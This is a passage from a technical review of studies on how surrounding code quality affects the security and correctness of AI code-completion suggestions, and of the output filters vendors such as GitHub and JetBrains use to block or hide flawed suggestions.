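For the part of the study that varied the context, Pearce and colleagues used a small Python web application. Copilot had to write a function that removes an email address from every subscription in a database. The risk was SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text unchecked into a database command. The team made 16 separate changes to the file, including these six:

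| Change to the file | Vulnerable programs | Top suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 (24%) | Safe |
| Safe database function added above | 0 of 18 (0%) | Safe |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 (94%) | Vulnerable |
| Database login details moved out of the code | 8 of 25 (32%) | Safe |
| Spelling mistakes in names and comments | 13 of 23 (57%) | Safe |
| Comment describing the task removed | 13 of 25 (52%) | Safe |
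| Tabs instead of spaces | 9 of 25 (36%) | Safe |

The result meets the definition of quality matching because Copilot could write a safe function, and usually did in the unchanged file, but almost always wrote an unsafe one below an unsafe example. Comparing against the unchanged file also separates the two effects that the Codex experiment mixed. The vulnerable function raised the share of vulnerable programs by 70 percentage points, and the safe function lowered it by 24.

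The result for the unchanged file may have been due to chance, however. The 14 changes that didn't add a database function were mostly trivial, such as a different author's name or a reworded comment. Across these changes, 129 of 346 programs were vulnerable (37%), and the share for a single change ranged from 16% to 57%. Compared with that 37%, the share was still 57 points higher with the vulnerable function and 37 points lower with the safe one. But a difference of 10 or 20 points between two versions of a file would mean little in a test of this size. *Developers and Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity in a 2023 test, in which Copilot wrote different Java methods when given different descriptions with the same meaning.

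Copilot could have produced this result by copying a pattern, without inferring anything about the author. The added function performed the same kind of operation as the missing one, so it served as a template. If Copilot's output had depended on how careful the author seemed, other signs of care should have mattered too. But moving the login details out of the code, which is good practice, didn't lower the share of vulnerable programs. Spelling mistakes did raise it, but removing a comment had almost the same effect, and misspelt names also give a model less information about the task.

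In another task, better surrounding code did seem to help. Copilot had to write code that checked whether a user was a moderator, and 11 of its 22 programs contained login details written directly into the code. When the file already loaded those details from outside the program, only 1 of 22 did. Pearce and colleagues suggest this is because good practice tends to appear next to other good practice in public code. A simpler explanation is that the improved file supplied the login details that Copilot would otherwise have had to invent.

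The percentages also don't show how often a programmer would have seen unsafe code. Because the team removed duplicates, the figure of 17 of 18 counts distinct programs, some of which Copilot might have produced far more often than others. The top suggestion is closer to what appears as ghost text, and the vulnerable function changed it from safe to vulnerable, as did three of the trivial changes to comments.

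### The same tasks on a newer Copilot

In *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023) repeated 29 of the Python tasks with Copilot version 1.77.9225 and judged the results in the same way, with CodeQL or by hand. They didn't repeat the part that varied the surrounding code, so their study shows whether Copilot had become more secure, but not whether it had become less sensitive to insecure code nearby.

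In the replication, 112 of 411 distinct programs (27.25%) were vulnerable. The replication compares this with 36.54% in the original study, but the original share for these tasks was 38.35%. The two original figures differ because of one task, for which the replication's table lists 1 vulnerable program out of 22, while Pearce and colleagues reported 11 out of 21. The top suggestion, which matters more for ghost text, was vulnerable in 5 of the 29 tasks, down from 11 in the original study.

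The number of vulnerable programs fell from 40 of 61 to 3 of 46 for tasks that involved storing passwords, but rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57 for tasks that involved loading data from an untrusted source. Some of the improvement may not be real, because most of the newer suggestions in one of the password tasks contained errors, and the researchers counted those as not vulnerable.

The overall fall may reflect improvements to Copilot, changes in how the researchers measured it, or both. In February 2023, GitHub had added a filter for three kinds of weakness, including SQL injection. In the tasks for those three kinds, the vulnerable share fell from 45% to 21%, and in the rest it fell from 36% to 30%. The filter may explain the larger fall. But Majdinasab and colleagues also removed duplicates more strictly and used a newer version of CodeQL, which no longer worked with some of the original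 custom checks for two of the three kinds.

### Places where people had written vulnerabilities

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested the Copilot extension for VS Code on 153 real vulnerabilities from open-source C and C++ projects. They removed the vulnerable lines and everything below them, then recorded Copilot's top suggestion. They prepared the files in a different editor so that Copilot couldn't see the code before it was removed.

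Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in 51 cases (33.3%), reproduced the later fix in 39 (25.5%), and wrote something else in the other 63 (41.2%). The researchers first looked for exact matches with the old code. Three programmers then compared the remaining suggestions with both versions, without knowing which was vulnerable, and a suggestion changed category only if at least two agreed.

That is about 1.3 vulnerabilities for every fix, at the low end of the range that Jesse and colleagues found for ordinary bugs in research models. Neither study varied the quality of the context, so this result concerns common mistakes, not whether the model matches the quality of the surrounding code.

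The paper concludes that Copilot is not as bad as human developers, but the comparison favours Copilot because every case is one that a person got wrong. A fair comparison would also need cases where people wrote safe code and Copilot might not have. The researchers checked only for the original vulnerability in each case, so the 63 other suggestions could contain different ones.

The results also depended on the type of vulnerability. In 16 cases of unsafe input handling, Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 10 and never wrote the fix. Where the original code had failed to check for a null pointer (a reference to nothing), Copilot wrote the fix more often than it repeated the vulnerability.

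Copilot wrote the fix more often for newer vulnerabilities, in 16% of the cases published in 2017 and 41% of those published in 2019, while the share of repeated vulnerabilities hardly changed. The researchers couldn't check whether any of these files were in Copilot's training data.

### Later tests in working editors

*GitHub Copilot* (2024) reports a much larger test of correctness. The study used 1,760 problems from LeetCode, a programming exercise website, in each of four languages, and submitted more than 50,000 of Copilot's solutions to the site's own tests over two months. Copilot solved most of the problems, but its top-ranked suggestion wasn't always the best one. Because the exercises don't come with a surrounding project, the results can't show how Copilot responds to badly written surrounding code.

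In *Transforming Software Development* (2024), Pandey, Singh and colleagues studied 26 engineers at Cisco who used Copilot for their everyday work and kept logs. The researchers report that Copilot's code was better when the surrounding code was good, especially when functions and variables had descriptive names.

A programmer would see this pattern if Copilot matched the quality of the surrounding code, but the study didn't measure quality matching. It didn't compare Copilot's output on the same task in good and bad versions of a file, and its logs cover chat as well as completion. Descriptive names could also have helped simply by giving the model more information.

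*Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of next-edit suggestions, not ordinary inline completion. The researchers ran each of 120 security cases once in each of Copilot, Cursor, Zed and Trae, another AI-focused editor, and judged the results by hand. They counted 77.92% of the results as failures, but some of these were security fixes that the editor left unfinished, so the figure isn't the share of suggestions with a vulnerability.

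Some cases had insecure code in one part of the context but not at the cursor. In one group of ten, the programmer's recent edits contained an unsafe database pattern while the current code used a safe one. Cursor's suggestions followed the unsafe pattern in eight cases, Copilot's and Trae's in seven each, and Zed's in none. In another group, the insecure code was in the project's tests, and all four editors failed all ten cases.

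These results suggest that insecure code can influence an edit even when it isn't near the cursor. They don't show how large the influence is, because the study has no matching cases with clean context. Some of the forty failures might have happened with clean context too. For example, the tests in the second group handled file paths insecurely, but the 2021 preview of Copilot gave a vulnerable top suggestion in all three file-path tasks without any insecure example nearby.

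*Comment Traps* also tested Copilot and Cursor, using faulty commented-out code. Such code is a special case because a programmer may have disabled it for being wrong.

### The same model inside and outside an editor

If a flaw in another file makes no difference in a product test, the model may have received the flawed code without producing worse output, the product may never have sent that file to the model, or a filter may have hidden the bad suggestion.

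Lyu and colleagues tested Zed's open model, Zeta, both on its own and inside the editor. Their results show how much the parts of a product other than the model can affect the failure rate. The table gives this rate for three of the twelve kinds of case and for all twelve together.

| What counted as a failure | Zeta alone | Zed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption or hashing, with no insecure example in the context | 90% | 50% |
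| An unsafe database pattern copied from recent edits | 33% | 0% |
| A security fix left unfinished | 43% | 100% |
| All twelve kinds | 74.4% | 74.2% |

The overall rates are almost identical, but the rates for individual types of case differ by up to 57 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher rate of unfinished fixes in commercial editors to the pauses these products add before they request or show a suggestion. If a programmer mistakes such a pause for a sign that the fix is complete, the failure comes from timing rather than from the code the model writes.

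Chance and differences in scoring could explain some of the other differences. The researchers ran each case ten times on Zeta and scored the results mostly with software, but they ran each case only once in Zed and judged the result by hand. Zed may also have been running a different version of the model.

Testers usually can't rule out a change of model. Pearce and colleagues saved all of Copilot's suggestions because the service could give different answers later, and Majdinasab and colleagues couldn't find out which version the original study had used. A version number such as 1.77.9225 identifies only the software on the programmer's computer. The model runs on GitHub's servers, and GitHub can replace it without changing that number.

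A sudden update distorts a test less if the test compares conditions at the same time. A researcher could give a product the same task in clean, neutral and flawed versions of a project, in random order on the same day. An update would then affect all three versions about equally, so the researcher could attribute differences in output to the project rather than the date. The result would still describe only the product as it was that day.

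GitHub published part of Copilot's editor software in June 2025, which makes it easier for testers to check whether the flawed code reached the prompt. The model and any filters on the server remain closed.

### Why acceptance doesn't show that code is correct

Vendors have far more data than outside testers, but most of what they publish is about whether users accept suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a paper on JetBrains' cloud completion, reports that users accept about 30% of the completions they see, compared with 27.5% for Copilot in 2022.

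As with Cursor's suggestions, the acceptance rate can rise because the editor shows fewer completions. According to the same paper, JetBrains shows only a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. If it hid more of those that users would reject, the acceptance rate would rise even if the model wrote the same code.

*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites earlier research in which developers often accepted a suggestion first and left checking it for later. Lyu and colleagues also surveyed people, mostly professional developers, about next-edit suggestions and kept 269 responses. Of these respondents, 55.0% said they accepted suggestions because the code looked clean. When reviewing suggestions, 57.2% prioritized whether the logic worked, and only 12.3% explicitly checked security. These self-reports come from one large company and one university,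 but they suggest that developers may well accept an insecure suggestion if it looks tidy and works.

Such code also reaches published projects. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023) examined Copilot code that programmers had accepted and uploaded. Majdinasab and colleagues report that around 36% of it contained security weaknesses. The sample includes only code that the researchers could identify as Copilot's, so the rate for all accepted suggestions may differ.

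Comparing acceptance rates between well-written and badly written projects wouldn't show whether Copilot's suggestions match the quality of each project's code, because the developers judging the suggestions in badly written projects often wrote the flawed code themselves.

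## Output filters around completion models

Most completion products use output filters that trim, block or hide some of the model's suggestions, usually without any indication. These filters can keep programmers from seeing much of the flawed code. But a filter that catches the same share of flawed suggestions in every file still lets more through where the model produces more, so bad surrounding code still leads to worse suggestions.

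### Before the model runs

Filtering uses the least computation when it blocks a request before the model generates a suggestion. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* estimates that JetBrains could in theory skip two thirds of its cloud requests without users noticing, and close to 90% without losing any completions that users accept. A real product would save less, because it would have to predict which requests to skip.

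*A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) tests a model that makes this prediction. The researchers used data from Code4Me, an open-source plugin with about 100 monthly users. They treated automatic suggestions that users had rejected or ignored as examples of when not to offer a completion, and manual requests as examples of when to offer one. Code4Me takes 300 to 400 milliseconds to generate a completion, so a decision made after generation starts can still save computation by stopping the completion model partway.

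GitHub also checks the prompt. Salva says in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that a server tests it for toxic language, relevance to programming and attempts to manipulate the model. He lists no check on code quality, so a file full of ordinary bugs would presumably pass.

### Trimming and code checks

JetBrains editors cut each cloud suggestion so that it stays within one block of code (Pavlichenko et al., 2025). If the model wrote the loop in `mean` and then started a new function, the programmer would see only the loop.

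The company's local completion feature, which suggests one line at a time, keeps only candidates that reach the end of the line. In tests by Semenkin and colleagues, this rule raised the share of suggestions that exactly matched the rest of the line from 13% to 21%.

The local feature then checks the remaining candidates for undefined names, mismatched types and the wrong number of arguments. These checks are the slowest, so they run last and have a time limit. If they can't establish that a suggestion is correct, the editor hides it. Semenkin and colleagues found that this removed only 1% of valuable suggestions. The editor then picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate and closes any open brackets or quotation marks. JetBrains' 2024 releases used this design.

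Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (2022) describes similar checks in Google's internal tool, which had to return a completion in under 100 milliseconds. About 8% of suggestions in the language Go contained compilation errors, and the checks removed 80% of those. If the checks removed only suggestions with compilation errors, about 1.7% of the remaining suggestions still had one.

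Undefined names, which Ding and colleagues counted, are one kind of flaw that often follows bad context. An editor that looks up every name could hide many completions that contain them, but it might also hide a sensible call to a function that the programmer hasn't written yet.

### Public code, secrets and offensive text

Since June 2022, Copilot users have been able to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). GitHub explains in its code referencing documentation that Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of public repositories that is refreshed every few months. Depending on the settings, Copilot either discards a match or shows where the code appears and under what licence. Some Copilot products can't block matches and only show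 the references, as GitHub notes in its instructions for finding matching code.

This filter detects copied code, whether that code is good or bad. GitHub says that fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match, and Salva adds that matches occur mostly in new projects and files, and almost never when existing code provides context. The filter wouldn't catch a bug copied from the programmer's own private project, because that project wouldn't be in the index.

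Other filters target text that should never appear in a completion. Salva says that GitHub removes responses containing email addresses, IP addresses or login details written into the code, and checks for toxic language. JetBrains' local feature removes secrets, profanity and dangerous commands, such as those that delete a database. GitHub's current application card still lists filters for harmful and offensive content.

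### Known insecure patterns

In February 2023, GitHub (2023) announced a Copilot filter for three common weaknesses: login details written into the code, SQL injection, and path injection, in which a visitor's input can make a program open the wrong file. The filter used language models to approximate static analysis, the checking of code without running it. GitHub reported that the filter could recognise insecure patterns even in incomplete code, which was useful because a suggestion is often only part of a function. Copilot blocked the insecure suggestion and offered another.

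GitHub apparently still uses the filter in some form. The application card says that GitHub's filters detect and block insecure code. GitHub's FAQ names the same three weaknesses but says that the filters "either block or notify users", so users may still see some insecure suggestions, with a warning. Neither document says how many insecure suggestions the filters miss.

In the 2023 replication of the Copilot security study, the share of vulnerable programs in the tasks for these weaknesses was 21%, down from 45%. If the filter alone had caused this drop and had blocked no safe programs, it would have caught about two thirds of the vulnerable ones. Other things had changed too, so the true figure could be quite different.

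### Hiding suggestions that users would reject

Programmers can reject a suggestion even when its code passes every check. JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a small model that runs on the programmer's computer and predicts whether they will accept a suggestion. The model runs in 1 to 2 milliseconds and uses signals such as typing speed, the completion model's confidence and whether all the names in the suggestion exist. Its training gave extra weight to explicit acceptances and cancellations, and less credit to suggestions that programmers accepted and then edited heavily.

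In JetBrains' tests, the filter raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and lowered explicit cancellations by about 40%, while the share of code written through completion held steady. If users accepted as many suggestions as before, the editor must have shown about a third fewer. JetBrains introduced the filter in its 2024.1 editors and later added versions for more languages and for cloud completion with Mellum.

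Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues studied the same decision in Copilot. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, began with the time that a suggestion costs or saves. In simplified form, showing a suggestion saves time if the chance of acceptance, $p$, satisfies

$$p > \frac{V + L}{W - E}$$

Here $V$ is the time to check the suggestion, $L$ is the time waiting for it, $W$ is the time to write the code by hand, and $E$ is the time editing the suggestion after accepting it. If checking takes 3 seconds, writing takes 20 and editing takes 5, with no wait, the threshold is 3/15, or 20%. A one-second wait raises it to 27%. Cursor's reward produces a similar threshold, but Cursor trains the model itself to make the decision.

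The researchers couldn't predict these times well. Their best estimate of checking time explained only 13% of the variation. They therefore predicted acceptance alone, in two stages:

- The first model uses the code in the file and the recent session, including the programmer's last five actions. If it is confident enough, the software decides without generating a suggestion. Someone who has just rejected 30 suggestions in a row, for example, will probably reject the next.
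- If the first model is unsure, Copilot generates the suggestion. A second model then also considers the suggestion itself, including its length and Copilot's confidence in it.

The data came from 535 Microsoft programmers who wrote Python over two weeks and saw 168,807 suggestions. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, the second model would score the accepted one higher about 80% of the time. Without information about the suggestion, it would do so only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

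Mozannar and colleagues then used part of the recorded data to calculate what the filter would have hidden. At one setting, it would have hidden 25.3% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. Copilot could have avoided generating 12.9% of the suggestions. At a stricter setting that ignored the resources used to generate suggestions, the filter would have hidden 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

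| | Hiding 25.3% | Hiding 52.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden suggestions that users had accepted, per 100 originally shown | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Share of all accepted suggestions lost | 6% | 20% |
| Acceptance rate, from 22.5% without the filter | 28.3% | 38.0% |

The figures in the table are calculated from the published shares. The paper reports an acceptance rate of 45.6% for the stricter setting, but its formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions when it should subtract 4.6% of all suggestions shown. By either calculation, the stricter filter raises the acceptance rate considerably but removes a fifth of the suggestions programmers wanted.

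No programmer worked with the filter in this test. GitHub added a minimal version to Copilot after seeing earlier versions of the research. This version used simple information, such as whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and GitHub reported 4.5% fewer unwanted suggestions. GitHub's current application card doesn't indicate whether Copilot still uses it.

Acceptance also depends on things unrelated to the code. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers recalled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. Adding this information made predictions of acceptance more accurate, raising accuracy from 62% to 84%. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), which analyses data from a company's editors, the strongest predictors were the editor's version and the developer's past acceptance rate.

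Choosing between suggestions by predicted acceptance can favor ones that are too short to be useful. Mozannar and colleagues took the correct solutions to the 164 HumanEval problems, cut each off at every possible point, and used a model that predicts acceptance to choose among the resulting versions. When the prompt already contained the first lines of the solution, the model chose a version no longer than a fifth of the possible length in over 60 problems, and a single token in at least 40. A short fragment scores well because it is less likely to contain anything a programmer would reject, even though it saves hardly any typing.

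### What happens when the context gets worse

Suppose a filter catches 60% of flawed suggestions and wrongly blocks 2% of good ones. If $f$ is the flawed share of what the model writes, the flawed share of what the programmer sees is

$$\frac{0.4f}{0.4f + 0.98(1-f)}$$

The table uses the invented rates from the earlier hidden-quality calculation, in which a flaw near the cursor raises the share of flawed completions from 10% to 17.5%.

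| Per 100 suggestions written | Average file | File with a flaw near the cursor |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions written | 10 | 17.5 |
| Flawed suggestions shown | 4 | 7 |
| Good suggestions shown | 88.2 | 80.9 |
| Flawed share of suggestions shown | 4.3% | 8.0% |

The filter is worth having because it more than halves the flawed share in both cases and cuts the difference between them from 7.5 percentage points to 3.6. But the share is still 1.8 times as high for the programmer with the flawed file, about the same ratio as without the filter. To bring that programmer's share down to 4.3%, the filter would have to catch 79% of the flawed suggestions for that file without blocking more good ones.

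Offering a replacement for each blocked suggestion doesn't change this. A replacement that the same model writes for the same file, and that passes the same filter, has the same 8.0% chance of being flawed. Sometimes there may be hardly anything to replace a blocked suggestion with, as when the 2021 Copilot was completing code below an unsafe database function.

The calculation assumes that the filter catches flaws equally well in both files, but it may be better or worse at recognising the additional flaws that bad context causes. The flawed file produces 7.5 more flawed suggestions per 100 than the average file. If the filter caught all of these additional flaws, 4.7% of the suggestions the programmer sees would be flawed, and the effect of context would nearly disappear. If it caught none of them, the share would be 12.5%, almost three times the rate in the average file.

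### Recognisable flaws and plausible mistakes

A filter works best when a flaw has a fixed form or breaks a rule that software can check. Here are some suggestions a model might make in the project that contains `mean`:

| Suggested code | Problem | Check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `for v in values` without the final colon | Invalid Python | Syntax check |
| `total += vals[i]` | No variable called `vals` | Name check |
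| A password in quotation marks | Exposed secret | Secrets filter |
| A database command with a visitor's unchecked text | SQL injection | Filter for insecure patterns |
| `for i in range(1, len(values)):` adding `values[i]` | Skips the first number | None of these |

The last suggestion is valid code, and all its names exist. Its loop, which starts at 1, would be correct in a function that should leave out the first number. A filter that blocked every loop starting at 1 would hide good code. To block only the wrong loops, it would need to determine what each function is for, which is close to the task the completion model has just failed.

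A test could expose the mistake, but an editor would need a suitable test and a program complete enough to run, and it would have to run the test within a fraction of a second. Salva says GitHub checks suggestions for "obvious bugs" but does not explain which bugs count as obvious.

Filters may weaken the effect of bad context on some security flaws and simple coding errors, but they may do little about wrong logic, such as a loop copied from the faulty `add_up`, which is exactly the kind of mistake that quality matching would produce. A filter for SQL injection can recognise the pattern whether the model learned it in training or copied it from the file. Filters can likewise catch undefined names like those in the study by Ding and colleagues.

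A filter that predicts acceptance could strengthen the link between the quality of suggestions and the quality of the surrounding code. JetBrains' filter uses several signals, including whether a suggestion resembles the lines around it, but JetBrains hasn't said how this signal affects the result. The filter might catch some copied mistakes if it learned to hide near-duplicates, but it would favour those mistakes if it learned that programmers accept code that looks familiar.

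### Why vendors use filters as well as training

Filters have practical advantages over retraining. JetBrains says that training a better completion model takes a lot of time and money, and that it can't examine bad suggestions because it doesn't store users' code. Its filter needed only anonymous logs and fits in a 2.5 MB file. GitHub released an improved version of its own display filter in January 2023, without waiting for a new language model.

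A filter can also stay in use when the model behind it changes. GitHub has replaced Copilot's completion model several times since 2023 and still documents a filter for insecure code. Because a filter is separate from the model, it is easier to audit. A tester can run it on a fixed set of good and flawed suggestions and count the flawed ones it misses and the good ones it blocks, without explaining why the model wrote any of them. A simple rule, such as requiring every name in the code to exist, is easier to inspect than a language model that judges security. If a vendor trained that language model on much the same code as the completion model, the two might overlook the same flaws.

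A filter can block the faulty loop but can't write the correct one, so the programmer gets nothing when there is no good alternative. Training could make the model more likely to write the correct loop, provided it rewards correct code in flawed files. It could also reduce mistakes that no quick check can detect.

Training and output filters can also work together. Pavlichenko and colleagues trained Mellum to stop in the right place, so it wrote less text that the editor would have cut. JetBrains kept the trimming rule for cases where the model still continues past that point.
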